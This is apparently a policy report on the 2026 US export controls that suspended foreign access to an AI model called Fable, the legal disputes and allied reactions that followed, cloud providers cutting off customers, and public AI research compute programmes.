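The order made sense as written only on the last reading, which faces the most objections. That reading conflicts with the BIS opinions that had kept chip rentals outside export control, and software companies had also relied on those opinions. In 2016 BIS added that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use. This suggests that House members thought BIS lacked that power, though legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt.

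Commerce's best argument is probably based on distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of distilling Claude. If enough answers transfer much of a model's ability, access looks more like a slow release. But the objection about object code applies here too, because the law does not treat the possibility of laborious copying as a release.

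The argument based on dangerous answers is more promising. US law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled. A licence requirement on that basis could cover specific kinds of help with hacking. It would not clearly cover a Canadian asking Fable to edit a letter, unless Anthropic's filters were so poor that only a total ban could block the dangerous answers. Lutnick's letter also named the models, not a category of answers.

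The Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on model weights would not have helped Commerce, since it did not cover such customers. The November rule on chip rentals avoided the question by controlling the chips, but BIS cannot do the same with a model that stays on American servers, because only questions and answers cross a border.

### What a court could review

Export controls are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on court review of agencies, so a challenger could not make the usual arguments that Commerce gave no reasons, ignored evidence about comparable models or skipped public notice. That mostly leaves claims that the order was unconstitutional or that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said claims of the second kind rarely succeed, because the agency must have broken a specific prohibition in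 a statute. A judge could therefore conclude that Commerce had misread the word "release" and still have no ground for overturning the order.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled. It argued that the order went beyond the statute it was based on, and that Fable and its answers count as informational materials. The second argument may fail because the statute that protects such materials governs sanctions, and the order was not based on that statute.

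Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that in March some lawyers expected courts to quickly strike down another measure, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". The designation was still in force in June.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which gave the government a good argument that the court had nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that he had expressly kept the right to reimpose them. Even so, an order can have most of its effect within 18 days, and few lawsuits reach a judgment that quickly.

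### How dangerous Fable was

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Business Recorder). He said the flaw let users get a working cyber weapon. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several sources said the government had called the launch the first test of its new executive order on AI. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, was responsible for assessing them.

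Loveless gives the best version of this case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believe foreign attackers may get a dangerous capability within hours, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later, because a few weeks of lost sales matter little if the danger is real.

Anthropic disputed both the danger and the claim that it had refused to fix it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never declined to fix anything. In later tests, three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software weaknesses Amazon had reported Fable finding. Fable had also shown how an attacker could exploit one of the weaknesses,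 and at least eight other models, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

A restriction protects people only if attackers cannot get the same capability elsewhere. If a Chinese model can do the same thing, and the US government cannot withdraw it, barring foreigners from Fable mainly takes a tool away from defenders. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls (HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*). Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, said the government's response was out of proportion to the report's contents.

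An administration official told Axios that other models did not pass the bar set by Mythos. The government may have worried that one gap in Fable's safeguards would lead to others, and eventually to everything Mythos can do. Anthropic's tests don't rule that out, because they covered only what was in the report. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had an obvious interest in playing down the problem.

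But the government has published no evidence of a larger gap. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and called both extraordinarily strong. If the earlier safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the models had to go offline that evening. The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of the danger more than the government's. The two sides give conflicting accounts of whether Anthropic took the first calls seriously enough, and no other public evidence settles the question.

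Some people suspected that the June order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon designation came after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected to the government using export controls selectively against a company it disliked. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later makes it less likely that a grudge was the only motive, although the government threatened Anthropic with prosecution and only made a request to OpenAI.

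### Reactions in allied countries

The European Commission said within two days that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)). G7 leaders met in Évian, France, that week. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) described the allies as unsettled and said the cut-off had confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch". The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models.

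Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly raised the risk of depending on so few suppliers (Tech Jacks Solutions). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order made no exception for the institute's staff or any other British user.

In late June, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, after France dropped its objections. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, an article for the think tank CEPA, says that the EU got informal guarantees that it would not have to copy American chip controls, for example on ASML's machines. The EU's negotiator, Roberto Viola, made guaranteed access to American chips and models his top request but did not get it.

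Allied governments therefore changed their rhetoric but little else. By October the EU and Canada were preparing a partnership agreement, which Reiners connects to their search for alternatives to American AI, but they had other reasons to cooperate more closely. The EU's plans for technological independence, including its public AI computers, began before June, though the suspension probably made them easier to defend.

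The order also undercut the administration's programme to sell complete American AI systems abroad. An industry source told Axios that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to systems that the US government might disable (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

Policy changed most in the United States. On 2 June, a week before Fable's launch, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers would also choose trusted partners for early access. The order expressly stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. A president would need authority from Congress to require licensing, and Just Security expected courts to stop an attempt without it. The letter to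 Anthropic, by contrast, relied on a statute, though that basis was disputed, and the statute keeps most challengers out of court.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the government asked it to limit the launch because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), CAISI ran more tests, the government approved a wide release, and the public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

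At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not come forward.

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) describes the framework as a de facto licensing system. He notes that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a developer could still share an unreleased model with another government. The last question matters to Britain because its institute does the same kind of testing as CAISI.

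Conner works at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, but people with very different politics had reached the same view. On the day OpenAI limited its launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

The label seems mostly right. Officials told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration, and a developer that ignores them can expect a letter like Anthropic's. In some ways a developer is worse off than an applicant for a chip licence, because the applicant can look up the TPP threshold, while the executive order told officials to use classified tests to decide which models count. But the delays have been short so far, with both cases from the summer ending in less than three weeks.

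Many critics accept that the government should sometimes be able to stop a release. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for such a power, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These limits would also help allies, though the proposal is not mainly about them.

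### What would make an assurance credible

Reiners thinks Europe's fears are exaggerated. In his view, officials reacted hastily to a reported flaw with the only tool they had, and a White House that wanted to coerce Europe had ways to do it that would hurt American companies less. He still argues that Washington should guarantee allies access to American AI, because the fear alone pushes them towards other suppliers. He is probably right about the motive, but a hospital in Lyon that loses its model is harmed even if nobody meant to coerce France.

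A verbal guarantee would offer little protection if the official who gave it could withdraw it as easily as Lutnick could change his list of approved users. A G7 trusted-partner scheme would have the same weakness if Washington kept sole control of the membership. A statute would be stronger, because a commerce secretary cannot repeal one. If Congress had made every such letter lapse after 14 days unless Commerce published its reasons, the government would have had to show its evidence for the controls on Fable by 26 June or let them end.

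The guarantee would also have to be narrow enough for Washington to keep in a real emergency. No government will promise never to withdraw a model that proves dangerous, and allies would not believe one that did. Washington could more plausibly promise that an older model will stay available whenever it suspends a new one. Opus 4.8 remained online throughout June, so the United States could have kept this promise without doing anything differently, and an older model would meet most of the needs of a hospital or ministry. Customers can also prepare for suspensions in their contracts. Spencer Fane suggests requiring suppliers to give prompt notice of any government restriction and to help customers move to another model.

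It would also help if a European company ran a copy of the model in Europe. An American order could not stop that copy overnight, though it would become outdated without updates. Anthropic would have to trust the company to protect the weights from theft. BIS could block the transfer beforehand with another letter, and its case would be stronger than in June because weights are the clearest example of an exportable technology.

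Europe could also threaten to withhold supplies if the United States broke a promise. The chip industry needs ASML's machines, and Reiners notes that Washington wants European help against China's hold on critical minerals. China got concessions in 2025 because it could stop American factories. An agreement that tied European supplies to American models would be more credible than a promise alone, but allies rarely want to threaten each other, and a dispute could cut off both the supplies and the models.

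Allies can also download Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi without any promise from Washington. These models are cheap to run but raise their own security concerns. An American guarantee has to compete with that option. It would also cover only the government's decisions, and Anthropic and OpenAI can close a customer's account for their own reasons.

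## Cloud and AI companies that cut off customers

When the US government wants to stop somebody from using a cloud service or an AI model, it usually orders a company to cut off access. Companies also close accounts without an order. In four cases from 2025, the legal pressure ranged from a direct ban to none. Microsoft was the provider in three. Most of the services were email, office software and storage, but a customer that rents AI chips signs similar contracts and faces the same laws.

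### The International Criminal Court

On 6 February 2025, President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, then chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), over the court's investigations of American and Israeli officials. The sanctions forbid American people and companies to provide services to him. JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* puts the maximum criminal penalty for violations at 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

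Microsoft (2025) denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. It said it had been in touch with the court since February about "the disconnection of its sanctioned official", without saying who had disconnected him. In February 2026 a Microsoft vice-president, Hugh Milward, told British MPs that the ICC had made the decision to disconnect him, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). When an MP suggested that Microsoft had had to follow the sanctions, Milward answered "We did", then added that the ICC switches its own users on and off. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record, but maintained that the court made the decisions about user access.

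American law left Microsoft little choice but to stop serving Khan, whoever closed his account. Microsoft kept serving the court, which the law did not yet forbid.

In response to the warning, the ICC began replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a company owned by the German state. It confirmed in October 2025 that the change was under way. *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC* (Quell, 2026) cites three court employees who said the move had taken place by September 2026. Office software was probably easier to replace than the systems that handle evidence. The prosecutor's office had signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract for evidence-management software with Relativity, a Chicago company, and stored evidence with another company in Boston.

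On 9 October 2026 the US Treasury put the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself on its sanctions list (OFAC's *Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2026)). The Treasury also issued general licences, which are exceptions that anyone can use without applying. According to Legal 500's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026), one allows cloud services and enterprise software support for the court, and another allows companies to maintain or wind down their contracts until 7 April 2027. American cloud companies can therefore still lawfully serve the ICC, though the Treasury can revoke the licences.

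Some companies had already stopped serving the court. CNews, a Russian trade publication, reported in September that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had given up its contracts with the court for fear of American sanctions. A Dutch company with no American business is not directly bound by the ban, but the executive order lets the US government sanction anyone who gives material support to a sanctioned person. A small provider that was sanctioned could lose its bank and software suppliers. The Dutch government had been trying since at least December 2025 to talk the court's suppliers out of overcompliance, the lawyers' term for doing more than the law requires.

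The EU's "blocking statute" can forbid European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, but Quell reports that it may not cover the International Criminal Court (ICC), which is an international body. Three ICC judges are suing the US government over the sanctions on them personally and the order behind those sanctions, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

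### Nayara Energy

The Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49% of Nayara Energy, which runs a refinery in India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. On 18 July 2025 the EU added Nayara to its sanctions list, and within days Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, including Outlook email and Teams. Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data, though it had paid for its licences in full (PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025)).

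Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, saying it had received no notice and that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension (Dhanam's *Microsoft relents after Nayara Energy moves court over service block*). In the meantime, it used an Indian provider, Rediff, for email (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*). The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July (Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). Two days later, with its services restored, Nayara withdrew the case. The judge left it free to return to court (Informist's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea in HC after Microsoft restores critical svcs*, 2025).

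EU sanctions bind companies formed in the EU, and others only for business they do there. An American company and its Indian subsidiary can therefore serve an Indian refinery without breaking the sanctions if no European staff, subsidiary or data centre takes part. Microsoft has a large Irish subsidiary and may have feared that some of its service to Nayara passed through that subsidiary. Nayara blamed "Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions (WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025)). Microsoft restored access quickly, which supports Nayara's view that the law did not clearly require a total cut-off, although Microsoft was still discussing the matter with the EU at the time. There was no judgment, so the legal question is still open.

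### The Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft began a review on 15 August and disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services on 25 September. The same day, its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He cited no law requiring the suspension.

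Investigators looked at Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and internal emails, rather than the unit's files, because the company had promised its customers privacy. They found evidence that supported parts of the article, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that *The Guardian* had sources with information Microsoft could not get. A cloud company that bans mass surveillance can therefore still depend on journalists to find out when a customer breaks the rule.

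Microsoft told the Israeli defence ministry about the decision and discussed it with officials, but *The Guardian* had alerted the unit much earlier. The newspaper later reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. The only legal challenge reported at the time came from people who thought Microsoft had done too little. Their complaint, filed in Ireland in December, accused the company of processing data illegally and helping to hide the evidence (O’Carroll (2025), in *Complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland for allegations of "facilitated war crimes"*).

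### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025 Anthropic, which already refused to serve customers in China, extended the ban to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. The ban includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. It took effect immediately, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Majority ownership is only one example of control, so a Singaporean company with a 49% Chinese owner can't be certain of keeping its account.

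Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons for blocking sales to Chinese-owned companies. Chinese law can force them to share data or help intelligence services, and they could use Claude's answers to train competing models. No law required Anthropic to block these sales. An executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

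Anthropic offered no transition period or appeal. ByteDance's coding tool Trae lost access to Claude in November 2025 and kept operating with models from other developers. A software company can often make that change in days, because most coding tools can send the same request to several models. Checking who owns a company is much easier than checking the nationality of every user, as the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 would have required.

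### What the contracts allow

Cloud companies' standard contracts let them cut off customers. Microsoft's terms for business customers let it suspend a service if the customer doesn't pay, breaks the acceptable-use policy or creates a security risk. Microsoft promises to suspend only as much as necessary, and to give notice unless it reasonably believes it must act at once. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, can end its standard agreement immediately to comply with the law or a government request. If AWS ends a contract without cause, it must give 30 days' notice, and the customer then has another 30 days to retrieve its data, but a customer removed for cause has no such guarantee.

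Under these clauses, the provider first decides whether a customer has broken the rules and what a new sanction means. The customer can go to court afterwards. Nayara could do this in Delhi because its dispute was with Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, but many contracts require disputes to be heard in courts near the provider's headquarters. Large customers, especially governments, can negotiate longer notice or a guaranteed handover, while small companies usually have to accept the standard terms.

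### Why a local data centre is not enough

The ICC's location in the Netherlands did not protect Khan's account, because American sanctions apply to American companies, including their foreign branches. The sanctions usually do not apply directly to a separately incorporated subsidiary in Ireland or Germany, but its American parent is not allowed to help it serve a sanctioned customer. Few subsidiaries could run a cloud for long without the parent's engineers and software.

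Another American law, the CLOUD Act of 2018, requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails held in Dublin. US investigators normally need a judge's warrant to read the contents of an account. The provider can ask the court to cancel an order if the customer is not American and compliance would break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but the EU does not, so a provider facing a conflict with EU law has to rely on weaker general arguments about respect for foreign law.

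In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French approval. He said he could not, which was legally correct, and added that it had never happened.

The CLOUD Act covers access to data and gives no power to shut a service down. A hospital should therefore consider who can read its data separately from who can stop its software from running. European providers can also receive foreign orders for data. In 2024 a Canadian court ordered France's OVHcloud, which has a Canadian subsidiary, to produce data from servers in France, Britain and Australia.

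### Sovereign clouds

American companies responded to these worries with "sovereign cloud" products, which they say offer local control over the service. Some run in the provider's data centres with local staff. In others, a local company runs the American software. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, sells Google's cloud technology this way. Microsoft also offers Azure Local, which runs on machines in the customer's own building. Milward told MPs that it can work without a connection "over a period of time for certain types of workload". He also said Microsoft would defend government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end". This promise has some value, but Microsoft would have to obey an order while challenging it in court, unless a judge suspended the order.

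AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It is separate from the rest of AWS and belongs to a German company that Amazon owns.

Customers can keep their encryption keys on hardware outside AWS. If an American order then forced AWS to hand over stored data, it could provide only encrypted files. But a chip can't normally run a model on encrypted data, so the server has to decrypt the data to process it. During processing, the customer relies on AWS's server design, which AWS says gives its own staff no way to see the data. Holding the keys also doesn't prevent a cut-off, because a customer can't reach its files if AWS closes the account.

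Only EU residents operate the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, and AWS plans to move to staffing it only with EU citizens. An executive in Seattle could not simply switch off the machines remotely. But the German company that runs it is a GmbH, so its owner can give the managers binding instructions unless they break German or EU law. An order to close one customer's account under the contract might be lawful, and the managers would then have to follow it.

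AWS says its European Sovereign Cloud can run indefinitely without a connection to the outside world, and that its European staff have access to a copy of the source code. If updates stopped, those staff could therefore keep the service running and fix urgent faults. But they would struggle to keep developing software that thousands of engineers elsewhere had written, and they would still need new chips and drivers from Nvidia. The service would probably work well for months and then fall behind.

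AWS's product therefore protects well against a search of stored data or a broken connection, but less well against sanctions on a single customer. Nobody has yet tested it against either kind of American order. S3NS does better on ownership, because Google cannot instruct S3NS's managers as a parent company could, but it still depends on Google for updates.

### Who gets scarce chips

A customer that loses one provider has to find capacity at another, and AI chips are often sold out. CoreWeave, an American AI cloud company, had $55 billion of unfilled orders in late 2025, its vice-president Ben Richardson told the British committee. Providers prioritise customers largely by money and commitment.

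CoreWeave's filing for its 2025 share sale described contracts that commonly lasted several years, with customers paying 15 to 25% in advance. Most of its revenue came from "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the customer pays whether or not it uses the machines. Suppose a university needs 500 H100s at $2.50 an hour. On a four-year contract, this would cost

500 × $2.50 × 35,040 hours ≈ $43.8 million

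and the advance payment would be between $6.6 million and $11 million. A university that needs the chips for only three months would have to use the short-term market, where capacity is less certain.

Cloud companies also compete with their customers for chips. In January 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company's cloud business would have grown by more than 40%, instead of 39%, if it had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft had kept some of them for its own products and research.

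Investment deals can also secure access to compute. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Nvidia supplies CoreWeave, owns shares in it and agreed in September 2025 to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. In a 2025 report, US Federal Trade Commission staff found that earlier, similar deals had required AI developers to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. They warned that such deals could affect other developers' access to compute and make it harder for the developers involved to switch providers.

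These arrangements have an ordinary business purpose, because data centres are expensive and lenders want to see that somebody has promised to pay for them. But they can affect a small buyer much as a refused licence would, and the buyer has no official decision to challenge.

### Market power and the cost of leaving

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a two-year investigation of cloud services in July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, so if weak competition had raised prices by 5%, they would have overpaid by about £500 million a year. The CMA gave this as an illustration, since it is hard to know what prices would be in a more competitive market.

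France's competition authority reached a similar view in 2023. It found that AWS had 46% of French revenue from cloud infrastructure and platforms in 2021, and Microsoft had 17%.

Both authorities were concerned about egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their cloud. At AWS's published rates, moving 500 terabytes costs about $29,000. A company with that much data would notice the cost but rarely stay because of it. Since 2024, the three largest providers have also waived the fee for customers who leave completely. Rewriting software built around one provider's databases and security tools can take a team many months. The CMA also found that Microsoft's licensing terms made it more expensive to run products such as Windows Server on rival clouds.

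AI work is sometimes easier to move. A developer that rents bare Nvidia machines can run the same code on another provider's Nvidia machines, if any are available. A developer that has adapted its code to Google's TPUs or Amazon's own chips would have to rewrite more of it. The low switching rate suggests that few ordinary businesses could leave in the days that Nayara had, but it doesn't prove that every AI customer is unable to move.

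The CMA's investigators recommended that the agency consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose special rules on them. In November 2025 the European Commission opened its own investigations into whether to regulate the two companies' clouds under the Digital Markets Act.

### EU law on cloud sovereignty

The EU has no general law that requires public bodies to use European clouds. The main rules in force are in the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. A customer can leave a cloud provider with at most two months' notice, and the provider must normally help it to move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027 providers may not charge for switching, including egress fees for transferring data out. These rights do not help customers who lose their accounts without warning. The act also requires providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreign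 governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if that would break European law. An American company can therefore face a US order to hand over data that European law forbids it to release, and the act does not free it from the US order.

Some national rules are stricter. France requires its ministries to keep especially sensitive data in clouds protected from foreign access. To get France's highest security label, SecNumCloud, a provider must limit each non-European shareholder to 24% and all of them together to 39%. AWS's German company would not qualify, but S3NS received the label in December 2025.

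EU countries have argued for years over whether a common certificate should also require immunity from foreign law. France wanted this requirement, but several others feared it would raise prices and reduce choice, and a 2024 draft dropped it. In October 2025 the Commission took a softer approach, introducing a scoring system that applies only to its own purchases and covers ownership, exposure to foreign law and the origin of software and hardware. It first used the system for a tender worth up to €180 million.

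The Commission's Cloud and AI Development Act, which is not yet law, is supposed to go further, with common rules for public bodies that buy cloud services and measures to at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. More data centres in Europe would reduce dependence on American cloud companies only if European companies ran a good share of them.

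## Public computers for AI research and who may use them

Some governments provide AI compute to researchers and start-ups for free or below the market price. The gatekeeper is usually a committee that decides which projects get time on the machines, and how much. The four programmes compared here are the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), the AI Factories of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), and the IndiaAI Mission. By a rough count, they together have less than 1% of the world's AI compute.

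### How far universities are behind

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on large general-purpose models that leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. The average was 46 because a few projects used a great many. In the study's survey of 229 first authors, nearly half of those whose papers gave a GPU count said they had used more than they reported. Companies dominated the projects with the most computing power.

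Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) reported similar results from an earlier survey in *$100K or 100 Days*. In April 2024 they asked 50 academics what computing they could use, and the typical answer was four GPUs for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media, so the percentages are rough.

Universities built about 65% of the largest AI models in 2012 and 10% in 2023, according to research cited in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Companies now make over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

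It is less clear how much academic research would improve with more chips. Hao and colleagues found that papers from institutions with more computing power get more citations, but famous laboratories tend to have more of both. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from papers at leading language-processing conferences. In an older survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, more respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success. A public computer probably won't turn a weak laboratory into a strong one, but some work, such as training a model many times to find out which change improved it, requires a lot of chips.

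### The four programmes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024 and runs it with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors (NSF, *NAIRR at 2 years*). The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent (Government Executive, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, 2026). *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists five federally funded systems with a total of 1,360 H100s or similar chips, plus older GPUs and the private contributions. The federal systems also serve other research, so NAIRR users get only part of the systems' computing time.

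Applicants must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, but most of the machines are open to foreign citizens. Eligible organisations include universities, non-profits, public agencies, and small companies with federal grants (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*). Users must publish their results openly.

Britain's main machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each combining an H100-class GPU with a CPU. Dawn, in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. According to the OECD, the government has committed over £350 million to the two by 2030. The entry-level call for applications now covers Isambard-AI and a newer machine, Zenith (*Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, from UKRI, the national research funder).

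Researchers from any UK organisation can apply for up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, and small companies for up to 20,000. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* also describes a third route for projects lasting six or 12 months, with awards of between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours. About 8 million GPU-hours are available through that route, enough for 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest. This is roughly a sixth of what Isambard-AI can deliver in a year.

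The EU and the participating countries pay for EuroHPC's computers. Its 19 AI Factories, in 16 countries, offer computing time and expert help, and together cost €2.6 billion (EuroHPC JU). Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. EuroHPC allocates part of the time on each machine, and the host country allocates the rest.

Applicants to EuroHPC's AI factories must be established in an EU country or an associated one. Start-ups can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours over three months on a first-come, first-served basis, with a decision in four working days (EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*). Larger projects compete for awards of up to a year. EuroHPC has also presented a call for tenders for "gigafactories", which would each have roughly 100,000 advanced chips, about 18 times as many as Isambard-AI.

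India's government subsidises the use of chips owned by private companies, which bid to supply them through a public portal. A ministerial answer in the upper house of parliament in March 2025 gave an average price of ₹115 per GPU-hour, of which the state would pay up to 40% (Rajya Sabha, 2025). By February 2026 the portal had more than 38,000 GPUs at ₹65 an hour, or about 70 US cents, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Researchers, students, start-ups, small companies and government bodies can apply, but they must register through Indian identity systems (IndiaAI).

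India's government gives a 100% subsidy to start-ups it picks to build their own foundation models (Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*). It received more than 500 proposals and chose 12 start-ups in the first two phases.

### What an award buys

Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, show applicants an example of an excellent request. It asks for 50,000 hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, along with time on another system. The applicants estimate that an H100 would be about twice as fast, so the GPU part converts as follows:

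50,000 ÷ 2 = 25,000 H100-hours

25,000 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 3 H100s running day and night

OpenAI has said that training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, took 2.1 million H100-hours. That equals 84 such awards. The table shows the same comparison for other awards, treating a GH200 as equal to an H100.

| Award | GPU-hours | Chips running nonstop | Share of gpt-oss-120b's training |
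|---|---|---|---|
| UK entry route, 3 months | 10,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| NAIRR example, 12 months | 25,000 | 3 | 1.2% |
| EuroHPC fast route, 3 months | 50,000 | 23 | 2.4% |
| UK largest award, 12 months | 1,400,000 | 160 | 67% |
| EuroHPC largest award on MareNostrum 5, 12 months | 4,644,864 | 530 | 221% |

The last figure comes from Granted AI, a grants website that reproduces EuroHPC's terms. MareNostrum 5 is in Barcelona. Only the largest awards would be enough to train a model like gpt-oss-120b, and a developer would also need compute for experiments and failed runs.

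Smaller awards can still support good science. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100s could train Pythia-1B, a small open model made for research, in 18 days, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. A university team with an award of 50,000 A100-hours could train it 29 times, changing one thing each time.

### Scientific merit and government priorities

NAIRR accepts three-page proposals at any time, and at least two reviewers read each one. They judge whether the project is feasible and needs NAIRR, whether the team is ready and experienced, and whether the estimate of hours makes sense. They also consider how well the project fits NSF's focus areas, such as AI for scientific discovery. A second committee, with members from every organisation that supplies resources, then assigns successful projects to machines and may cut their hours. Applicants hear within three months. Decisions on smaller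 starter awards take two weeks.

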